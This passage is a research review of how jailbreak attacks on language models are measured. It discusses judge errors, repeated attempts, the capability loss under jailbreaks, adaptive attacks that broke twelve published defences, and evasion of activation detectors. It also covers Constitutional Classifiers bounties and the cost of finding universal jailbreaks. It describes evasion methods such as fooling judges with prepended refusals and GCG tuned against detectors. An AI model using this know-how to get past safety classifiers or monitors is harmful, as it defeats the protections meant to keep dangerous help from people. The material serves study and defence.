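Correcting for the judge's errors changes a reported 70% to 60% for the HarmBench classifier, and a reported 10% to 54% for Qwen2.5-7B. Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by precision alone, which removes false successes but doesn't account for missed ones. Either correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers as on the labelled ones.

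Gao then left the harmful answers unchanged and added harmless text around them. For the three prompted models, at least one addition reversed between 57% and 100% of the correct "harmful" verdicts. Putting a polite refusal before the harmful text was enough to reverse 39% to 88%. The additions rarely changed the classifier's verdicts, but a version of GCG optimized against its weights reversed 21 of 30 confident ones. Two people checked 80 of the answers with reversed verdicts and found that all were still harmful.

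The prompted models were small, and Gao didn't test the large commercial models that many studies use as judges. The refusal trick also fooled one of the human checkers twice, so a larger model might be fooled too. This weakness also matters in ordinary tests, because a model under attack may apologise and then comply even when nobody is trying to deceive the judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) presents a larger and more pessimistic audit. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and had people label 6,642 answers that a StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful. The paper counts 1,437 of these answers as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, which would mean that the judge was right about only 22% of them. The printed percentages reverse the two categories, but the paper also reports that answers became rarer as the harm rating rose, which supports the counts.

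The team then gave four other judges a sample that was half harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. HarmBench's classifier, for example, was right on 45% of Llama 3.1's answers to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

This is far below the 88% and 90% accuracy that Mu and Gao found for the same classifier. Most of the gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the answers. They excluded every answer the StrongREJECT judge had rated safe, including the plain refusals that any judge gets right, and kept every answer it had wrongly flagged as harmful. Other judges tend to make the same mistakes. The coin-flip result therefore applies only to doubtful answers. But an attack's reported successes are all answers that some judge has flagged, so errors on the doubtful ones matter a great deal.

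Using several judges is of limited help because they tend to make the same mistakes. The audit found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were mostly wrong. When all the other judges had misjudged an answer, the remaining one usually did too, and one judge's accuracy fell to 17% in such cases.

### Testing a filter with its own judge

A defence can look more effective than it is when the judge used to test it shares its errors. Suppose a developer filters a model's answers with a classifier that detects 80% of harmful ones, and measures the result with a judge that also detects 80%. If 100 attack attempts all produce harmful answers, the filter lets 20 through, so the true attack success rate is 20%. A judge whose errors are independent of the filter's detects 16 of those 20, giving a measured rate of 16%. If the judge is the same classifier as the filter, it misses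 all 20, and the measured rate is zero.

Real filters and judges fall between these extremes, and they can overlap without being identical. The defence in *ShallowDefend* trains a model to decide whether a conversation is safe before replying. The model's decisions agreed with outside judges about as well as those judges agreed with one another, which was only moderately. The researchers reasonably took this as a sign that the decisions were meaningful, but it also means that the defence and any one judge may miss some of the same harm. Because the judges disagreed about many individual answers, the researchers reported their results using several judges.

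Attackers can benefit from the same effect. Some automated attacks use a judge's score to decide what to try next, and may find answers that the judge wrongly scores as harmful instead of answers that are harmful. In the coin-flip audit, human readers found answers from later in such searches no more harmful than earlier ones. A judge that played no part in the attack or the defence gives a better test, if it doesn't make the same errors.

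### How many attempts?

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries, by the earlier formula 1 − (1 − p)^k with p = 1% and k = 100. In most published success rates, a request counts as broken if any attempt on it works, so the rates mean little without the number of attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues show how much a comparison between attacks can depend on the number of answers each may produce per request. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests when allowed up to 25 answers, while DeepInception succeeded on 32% with one. When both were allowed up to five, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%. Part of the fall came from also reducing the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one.

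They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any attack. With one answer per request, the success rate was zero according to all three judges. With 100 answers per request, it was 100% by the word search, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the StrongREJECT criteria. The researchers' own informal reading gave about 42%. An attack that gets 100 tries should therefore be compared with 100 tries at the plain request, or the effect of the extra tries may be mistaken for the effect of the attack.

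The judge's errors accumulate in the same way. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags one answer in a thousand, making 1,000 attempts per request will produce a false success on about 63% of requests. The coin-flip audit found this problem in Best-of-N, an attack that sends randomly altered versions of a request, up to 10,000 in that study. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

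### Why attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance and that no attempt affects another. Real attempts break both assumptions. An attacker who reads a refusal and rewords the request may have a better chance next time, while an attacker who sends the same text to a model without any randomness gets the same answer every time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) makes a related point about a common way of computing success rates. If a researcher has stored M answers to a request, of which m are successes, the chance that N of them picked at random include a success is exactly

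1 − C(M − m, N) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one success among 100 answers, a random ten include it 10% of the time. This is correct as a statement about the stored answers. It describes what an attacker could achieve in N attempts only if the answers came from attempts that really differed, either because the prompt varied or because the model or its defence did.

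Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time on half of the requests and never on the other half. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each request the attacker will have succeeded on about 43% of them, not the 63% that the simple formula predicts, and the total can never exceed 50%. Whenever difficulty varies, repeated attempts succeed on fewer requests than the formula predicts from the average rate.

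It also changes the shape of the curve. For a single request, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found a slower pattern when it averaged over many requests. If ASR is the attack success rate after N attempts, the results roughly fitted

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

which is called a power law. If b were 0.3, for example, every tenfold increase in attempts would halve the left-hand side, taking a success rate of 37% to 61% and then 78%. The researchers used the fitted curve to forecast results from a tenth of the attempts.

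*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines why the average behaves so differently from its parts. Biroli (2026) writes in *Escaping Alignment* that averaging over cases of unequal difficulty is well established as a possible source of power-law curves. Attacks succeed early on the easy requests, and progress slows because mostly hard ones remain.

Biroli argues that the result is not a true power law. In his model, each request has a basic level of resistance, and each altered version of it meets a further random barrier. The exponent b therefore rises slowly as the number of attempts grows. Biroli fitted the model's five adjustable numbers for each target on up to 100 altered versions per request, then used it to predict results at 10,000. If he is right, a developer who extends a fixed power law from a small test will somewhat underestimate a persistent attacker's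 success rate. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* had reported a slight bend of this kind for GPT-4o. But Biroli's evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of it from adding noise to the models' internal input vectors, which a user of a chat website can't do.

### Are jailbroken answers any good?

Judges are worst at telling whether a dangerous answer is correct, because they may lack the expertise, and so may human labellers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used instructions or fine-tuning to make Llama 3.1 models refuse mathematics or biology, then jailbroke them and marked the answers. They call the share of accuracy lost the jailbreak tax:

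tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy.

The jailbroken model's accuracy covers only the questions it answered, so an attack that often fails isn't penalised twice. If a model gets 80% of questions right normally and 60% when jailbroken, the tax is 25%, because its accuracy has fallen by a quarter.

They tested eight attacks, and the losses in accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewording the prompt, cut the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on primary-school maths problems by up to 91%, from its usual 94% to below 10%. Filling the prompt with examples of answered questions, or simply telling the model to ignore the instruction to refuse, did little damage. Since some attacks recovered nearly all of the original ability, the refusal training can't have caused the losses.

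An attack's success rate didn't predict its jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken. Harder maths problems didn't consistently raise the tax, and larger models didn't lower it in tests of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The researchers also reworded maths problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse them because of its real safety training. PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26% compared with the same problems reworded to mention unicorns and potions, which ruled out the odd wording as the cause.

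In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reached a more worrying conclusion about newer models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, and compared the models' accuracy with and without the jailbreaks. Most of the jailbreaks came from outside experts who had been attacking Anthropic's safeguards, and 19 used ciphers. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

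Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. Much of the improvement came from the stronger models' ability to decode ciphers. Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku couldn't, and a model that can't decode a question has little chance of answering it. Jailbreaks without ciphers reduced accuracy only slightly on models stronger than Haiku. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that was the best of the 28 at evading Anthropic's safety classifiers, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%.

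The jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that needed reasoning than on questions that needed recall. The average loss across all the models was 21.8% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 12.0% on a set that mostly tests knowledge of biology. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, where the model carries out a job in several steps, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40%.

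### Reconciling the two results

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because both found some attacks that barely reduced the model's performance and others that reduced it greatly. They differ most on whether a stronger model helps, and the choice of attacks may explain this. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and ciphers, which keep the whole question in the prompt, so any model able to recover it can do so. In the 2025 study by Nikolić and colleagues, the largest losses came from attacks in which another model reworded the prompt. They told that model to leave the question unchanged, but if it made the question less clear anyway, or surrounded it with distractions, a larger target model couldn't restore what was missing.

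The size of the tax also depends on the type of question. Someone who guesses on a four-option test still gets 25% right. The 70-billion-parameter Llama normally scored 79% on the biology questions, so even if a jailbreak had reduced it to guessing, the tax would have been only 68%. A maths problem with a numerical answer has no such floor, so losses can exceed 90%. Keeping the best of ten ways of asking also makes the 2026 losses look smaller, though it probably better reflects what an attacker would do.

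Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable. This seems right, even though the study covers only Claude models and most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. An attacker can choose the working jailbreak that reduces capability least, so the average loss gives little protection. Anthropic also had no obvious interest in finding that its strongest models stay capable when jailbroken. The main reason for caution is the loss on the agentic task, because helping someone with a long project takes more than answering exam questions correctly.

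Neither study measured whether the attacker gained help that was otherwise unavailable. Nikolić and colleagues note that this is often unclear, because an internet search might have helped just as much. Scales that rate jailbreak severity try to account for this. To measure it directly, however, researchers would have to compare what people achieve with a jailbroken model to what similar people achieve without one.

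## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

The success rate that a tester measures against a defence depends on which attacks the tester tries, as well as on the judge and the number of attempts. Let S(a, D) be the success rate of an attack a against a defence D. Anyone who relies on the defence wants to know the worst case,

R(D) = max S(a, D),

where the maximum covers every attack that an opponent could mount. Nobody can try them all, so a test gives only a lower bound on R(D). Suppose a developer collects 500 prompts that used to jailbreak a model, adds a defence, and finds that none of them works any more. For those prompts the success rate has fallen to zero. But R(D) could still be 100%, because an opponent whose old prompts fail will write new ones.

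Testing therefore calls for adaptive attacks, tuned to the particular defence. Security researchers usually also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This convention goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can quickly replace a lost key, but replacing the whole cipher takes much longer. Nasr and colleagues add that a test should measure the strength of the defence, not the limits of the tester. By the same reasoning, they don't count a defence as secure if a few days of computing on a cluster of processors can break it.

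By this standard, researchers had tested few language-model defences properly by 2025. Most developers had reused a fixed set of old attack prompts, or had run a standard attack such as GCG with little compute and without adapting it to their defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the way researchers tested image-classification defences ten years earlier.

### How the main defences should work

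The easiest defence is to add instructions to the prompt, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any text from an untrusted source, so that the model still follows it. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust. RPO uses a program to search for added wording that makes the model refuse a set of known attacks.

A developer can also fine-tune the model on known attacks, each paired with a safe response. This is refusal training with harder examples, so it has the same problem with mismatched generalization.

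Circuit breakers, a method from 2024, train the model's internal representations. A model's activations differ between harmful and harmless answers. The training disrupts the harmful pattern so that the model can't continue the answer, and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. This is appealing because the developer doesn't have to anticipate the prompt. A role-play story and a cipher look nothing alike, but if both lead to the same dangerous answer, they may produce similar activations.

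Reasoning-based refusal trains the model to work through its safety policy before it replies. This should help most against disguised requests, because a model that decodes a cipher in its reasoning can then assess the plain request. The published evidence is thinner than for the other methods. The SAVeR² measurements concern a model's predictions, not its resistance to an adaptive attacker, and o3's refusals depended on wording even though it reasons before answering.

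If the developer adds a safety classifier, an attacker has to get a harmful answer from the model and also get it past the classifier. If a jailbreak works on the model half the time and the classifier misses one harmful answer in ten, the attacker succeeds 5% of the time, provided the two failures are independent. They may not be, since a disguise that works on the chat model could also work on the classifier.

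### Twelve defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. They used gradient-based, reinforcement-learning, search-based and human attackers. For the human attacks, they ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the attacker that seemed most likely to beat it, and they checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited flaws in the scoring.

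| Defence | Approach | Main problem addressed | Result of automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Added instructions | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Training | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Added instructions | Prompt injection | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Added instructions | Prompt injection | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
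| MetaSecAlign | Training | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | Prompt injection | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
| MELON | Hidden check | Prompt injection | 95% |

Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, for example, had a rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks. The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

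Only two of the twelve defences, RPO and circuit breakers, were aimed mainly at jailbreaks, and the other ten deal with prompt injection. The study is therefore strong evidence that fixed test sets make defences look better than they are, but it directly tests only two jailbreak defences, neither of which relies on a separate classifier or on reasoning about policy.

The circuit-breaker result is the more important of the two, because circuit breakers were designed to protect against attacks that nobody had anticipated. A reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against them on every request in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Nasr and colleagues noticed no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the defences that add instructions and those that worked without them.

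Tests of the MELON defence give some idea of how much the attacker's knowledge matters. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model takes the same action both times, an instruction hidden in the data probably caused it. An automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of this check and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it, so keeping the design secret would have helped, but not much.

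On a selected subset of defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants in all of them. A case counted as a human success if any participant solved it, so the result doesn't show that a typical participant did better than the program. But a deployed product also faces many people at once, and only one of them has to succeed. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies keep paying people to attack their systems and tell those people exactly what defences are in place.

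They see some value in detectors, which are easy to install and stop some careless or opportunistic attackers. But many of the successful attacks contained nothing obviously suspicious, so a stricter detector would also have blocked many more harmless inputs.

### Training against an opponent that learns

In image classification, training on adversarial examples gave real protection only when researchers generated new examples against the current model at every step.

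*Learning to Attack and Defend*, by Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, tries something similar with language models. One model writes attacks and another defends, and the program updates them in turn. Let A be a judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how far the defender's reply fulfils a harmful request, and H a score for how well it answers a harmless one. The defender's training maximises

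average(1 − A) over harmful requests + average(H) over harmless requests.

The second term discourages the defender from refusing everything. The team trained a defender with 7 billion parameters against attackers with 7 and 14 billion. They reported that it was about as safe as defenders trained with rival methods and remained useful.

During training, though, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow range of attacks, and two recent techniques for keeping the attacks varied didn't solve the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that this may leave the defender weak against other kinds. They measured the defender's safety on standard collections of attack prompts, which doesn't show how it would fare against an attacker who developed new attacks against the finished model.

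### Detectors that read the model's activations

Some classifiers examine the chat model's activations instead of its text, on the theory that an attacker can disguise the wording of a harmful request more easily than the signs of it inside the model. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested four detectors of this general type against an attacker who had white-box access to both the model and the detector, and who used a version of GCG tuned to get past both at once.

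Their measure of success was

evasion rate = attack success rate × (1 − share of attacks detected).

One of the detectors, HiddenDetect, compares a prompt's activations with a refusal direction and raises an alarm if they match closely. Against Llama 2, 81% of the attacks produced a harmful answer and 78% did so without raising an alarm, so the detector caught only about 4% of the successful attacks. Against Vicuna, both rates were 90%, so the detector caught almost none.

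Zhang and colleagues propose a detector, MTK, that tracks how close a prompt's activations are to those of known harmless prompts at every layer of the network. They say a jailbreak starts out looking like a harmful request and moves towards the harmless ones in later layers. MTK still detected 85% of attempts under an adaptive attack on Vicuna, which is far better than HiddenDetect. However, Zhang and colleagues designed the attack themselves, and similar self-testing had failed to expose the weaknesses of the image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

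These attacks needed the model's weights and the details of the detector, which users of a commercial product don't have. The results show that activations aren't inherently hard to manipulate, but they don't show how well such a detector works against an attacker who can't see it.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The defenders' best case comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which trains safety classifiers using a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content the system should allow or block. The constitution allows explaining school chemistry, for instance, but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers for every category. Programs then translate these examples, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and the team trains the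 classifiers on the results. If a new threat appears, the team can change the constitution and generate new examples.

The 2025 system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Users saw the output as the model produced it, so the output classifier estimated after each token the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. It stopped the answer once this estimate passed a threshold.

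Sharma and colleagues wanted above all to prevent universal jailbreaks, which they define as techniques that draw detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. A novice trying to make a weapon would need many correct answers and couldn't tell which were wrong. If a project had ten steps and the attacker had a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all ten would be

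0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

The team uses a simple model of this sort, with a 60% figure from its most successful tester, to suggest that the classifiers could reduce the danger by several orders of magnitude. They call the model illustrative, and it assumes a lot. In a real project, the steps differ in difficulty, and an attacker who fails at one can try again or look elsewhere for the answer.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed by the focus on universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions also reveals a gap in the defence. His objection matters most when a single answer is enough to cause harm. The team's choice is easier to defend when the threat is a long weapons project, although attackers can still learn from partial successes where to continue.

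Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. The team estimated from usage logs that they spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten of the assigned questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and only nine answered more than six at that level. No report answered more than five questions in the full detail of an unguarded model.

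Many of the better scores came from reworded questions that had lost their harmful meaning, or from very long answers that happened to mention enough of the right terms, so the real leakage was probably smaller than these figures. One reported attack seemed to succeed completely, but only because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged the answer.

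The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a product. The team then built a more practical version and tested it automatically on jailbreak prompts written by a program. These prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The paper's summary puts these small increases next to the thousands of hours of human testing, but people had attacked only the prototype.

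### A week of public testing

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic accepted one of their jailbreaks as universal and considered another borderline.

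Anthropic points out two ways in which the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a product it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and fix any weakness it found. Both points are reasonable, but the participants had only a week, and the prizes were $10,000 and $20,000. A well-funded group could spend far more time and money.

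### The 2026 successor

Further testing showed that the input and output classifiers could both miss harm that was clear only from the prompt and answer together, because each classifier assessed only one of them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer alongside the prompt. This worked better but required 50% more compute.

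To reduce the cost, the team arranged classifiers in two stages. A cheap one checks every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one. The cheap classifier can afford many false alarms, because an alarm leads to a second check and not to a refusal. In the final version the first stage is a linear probe, which calculates

score = w · h + b.

Here h is the list of the chat model's activations across all its layers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The chat model already computes h to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a model about the size of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the team estimates that the probe takes around 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

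The probe must score unfinished text, but its training labels apply to whole conversations. A harmful conversation often opens harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the probe to score the opening as harmful too. The team therefore averages the score over 16 tokens and gives most weight in training to the places where the average is highest. Training then penalises confident false alarms heavily, but does not penalise low scores on the harmless opening of a harmful conversation.

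During one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the second stage. There a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

On a collection of old jailbreaks, combining a probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, whereas two ordinary classifiers more often made the same ones.

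Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Relative computing cost | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
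| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute. The final system needs about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and less than one-twentieth as much as the older design. According to Anthropic, it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

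The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's headline figure suggests. Anthropic compares the final rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025 and reports a drop of 87%. But the older figure was an increase in the refusal rate, measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it wasn't statistically significant. When the team rebuilt the older design for this comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Refusals may also be concentrated among people asking about certain subjects, which an average over all traffic doesn't show. If every refusal fell on a subject that made up 1% of conversations, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean refusing 5% of the conversations on that subject. Sharma and colleagues had already found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

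Testers found too few high-risk jailbreaks to distinguish the last three systems by robustness. If the final system were as easy to break as the two-stage system without a probe, testers would have found an average of 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest design's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation treats attempts as independent. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and payments partway through.

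Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Testers in the two-stage system's bounty programme found none either, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did, using substantial effort and automated tools. The final system could also have universal jailbreaks that its testers missed.

### Later attacks on the classifiers

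Government testers from the United States and Britain have also found universal jailbreaks in versions of the classifiers, and Anthropic says it used these findings to improve them. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack relied only on whether the system blocked each input. Estimates of the effort needed to break a defence, when based on the hours people need, may be much too high for an attacker with such a program.

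The attacks that Cunningham and colleagues found against the older classifiers also made the model less capable, an effect known as the jailbreak tax. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but it scored 32.3% under one of the attacks and 49% under another.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies describes working with OpenAI and Anthropic to find and fix attacks of this kind, and says that attackers and defenders develop together. Each round of testing therefore applies to one version of a system. Willison reports that in June 2026, during the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its newest models.

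### Is the research making progress?

Rando and colleagues argue in a position paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, that research on attacks and defences for language models may go another decade without meaningful progress. They think the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than they were for image classifiers. Two of the four authors, Rando and Carlini, work at Anthropic.

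Jailbreaks are hard to define because "harmful" has no formal meaning and the attacker's input has no natural limit. This also makes them harder to defend against. When there is a limit on how far each pixel can change, researchers can sometimes prove that no permitted change will alter an image classifier's answer. Nobody can offer such a guarantee for a chat model when neither the permitted inputs nor the forbidden outputs are precisely defined. Defences are also harder to evaluate because companies keep changing their models and safeguards, often without saying so. An outside researcher who repeats a test six months later may be testing a different system.

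One objection that Rando and colleagues discuss is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy versions to real security. They agree that the limit on pixel changes was artificial, but say it gave researchers a condition that any secure system would have to meet and a way to compare defences. They suggest that a paper should state whether it aims to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. Showing that a product gives out dangerous information is useful even without a formal definition of harm. For scientific understanding, they prefer narrower problems that researchers can measure exactly, such as jailbreaks in which the attacker controls only a prefix of fixed length.

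Rando and colleagues question the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks because some outputs are wrong in every context. They argue that the same information can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent. They are also sceptical of methods such as circuit breakers that look for harm in the model's representations, because similar methods detected adversarial images only until somebody designed attacks against them. The 100% success rate of attacks against circuit breakers supports their scepticism.

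The third view is that developers don't need a perfect model if several layers of safeguards make failure unlikely enough. Rando and colleagues cite Constitutional Classifiers as an example and accept that such systems protect users, but they worry that outsiders can't test a complicated system properly when the company keeps parts of it secret. Anthropic has been more open than this might suggest, since it described the architecture to its testers and published the number of breaches. However, Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details to protect the system, and nobody outside the company can rerun the bounty programmes on the same versions.

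Finally, many people in the field see progress because newer models are harder to attack, but Rando and colleagues accept this only for typical attacks.

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. By the worst-case standard, a model fails whether jailbreaking it takes 30 seconds or 100 hours. Nasr and colleagues say they were testing only whether each defence breaks, not how hard it is to break. Cunningham and colleagues did record how long their testers took. Universal jailbreaks for the input and output classifiers took an average of 27 hours to find, and the only one for the exchange classifier took 100. These times are the testers' own estimates, and the second figure rests on a single jailbreak. For a company deciding whether to release a model, going from 30 seconds to 100 hours is still a kind of progress, though it may last only until someone shares the jailbreak.

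## Jailbreaks of deployed frontier models: cost, breadth and severity

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. A company that accepts this can't withdraw a model every time somebody finds a jailbreak, so it has to judge each one by how much effort it took to find, how many harmful requests it works on, and what help it gives attackers that they couldn't get elsewhere. During 2026, independent testers, developers and the United States government tried to make these judgments for models in public use or about to be released, and they didn't always agree.

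### How universal is a universal jailbreak?

A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, but testers set different thresholds. Anthropic's 2025 bounty programme required answers to all ten questions. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, requires success on only 75% of requests but uses 72 per domain. Anthropic's post on Fable 5 gives no number and describes a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours.

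The threshold matters most for long projects. In a ten-step project like the one used to illustrate Constitutional Classifiers, a jailbreak that works 75% of the time at each step gets the attacker through all ten only 5.6% of the time. Adding an equally good jailbreak that fails independently would raise the chance of passing each step to 1 − 0.25² ≈ 94%, and the chance of completing all ten to 52%. Real jailbreaks tend to fail on the same difficult requests, so the improvement would be smaller, but the attacker's success still depends on how many jailbreaks are available as well as how widely each one works.

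### What it costs to find one

FAR.AI estimated this cost in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three carry the harmful request, for example inside a fictional technical document. The other 44 add something to it, such as a persona, an encoding or a follow-up message. An attacker can combine the blocks in more than 100 million ways.

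A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500, favouring components that had worked before. The team ran all 1,500 on each model in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To keep costs down, they dropped weak attacks early. An attack had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of a further 24, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. It counted as universal if it passed in at least one domain.

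| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The expert's results are more alarming than the prices. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those the expert chose. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The prices apply only to random search by an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would spend, though they are better for comparing models.

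Expertise seems to have helped attackers exploit the same gaps as the random attacks, but more efficiently. Random and expert attacks succeeded most often in nearly the same combinations of domain and vulnerable model, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations. The expert didn't tailor the attacks to any one model, which suggests that someone who did would find more.

An attack that works on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain costs $58 on average, and most of the attacks found at random worked in only one. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates these results by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. In biology, Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks even among the expert's attacks, though its predecessor, Grok 4.3, had ten.

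### How reliable are the counts?

Three automated judges had to agree before an answer counted as a success. One checked whether the answer complied, another whether it addressed the request, and the third whether it contained at least half of a list of harmful details for that request. Measured against human labels on 600 answers, the judges wrongly marked 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

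These errors make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. If the judges made them at the same rate on every attack, an attack would have to succeed on a share t of requests for which

0.764 × t + 0.023 × (1 − t) = 0.75,

which gives t ≈ 98%. The error rates surely vary from one attack to another, but FAR.AI's counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

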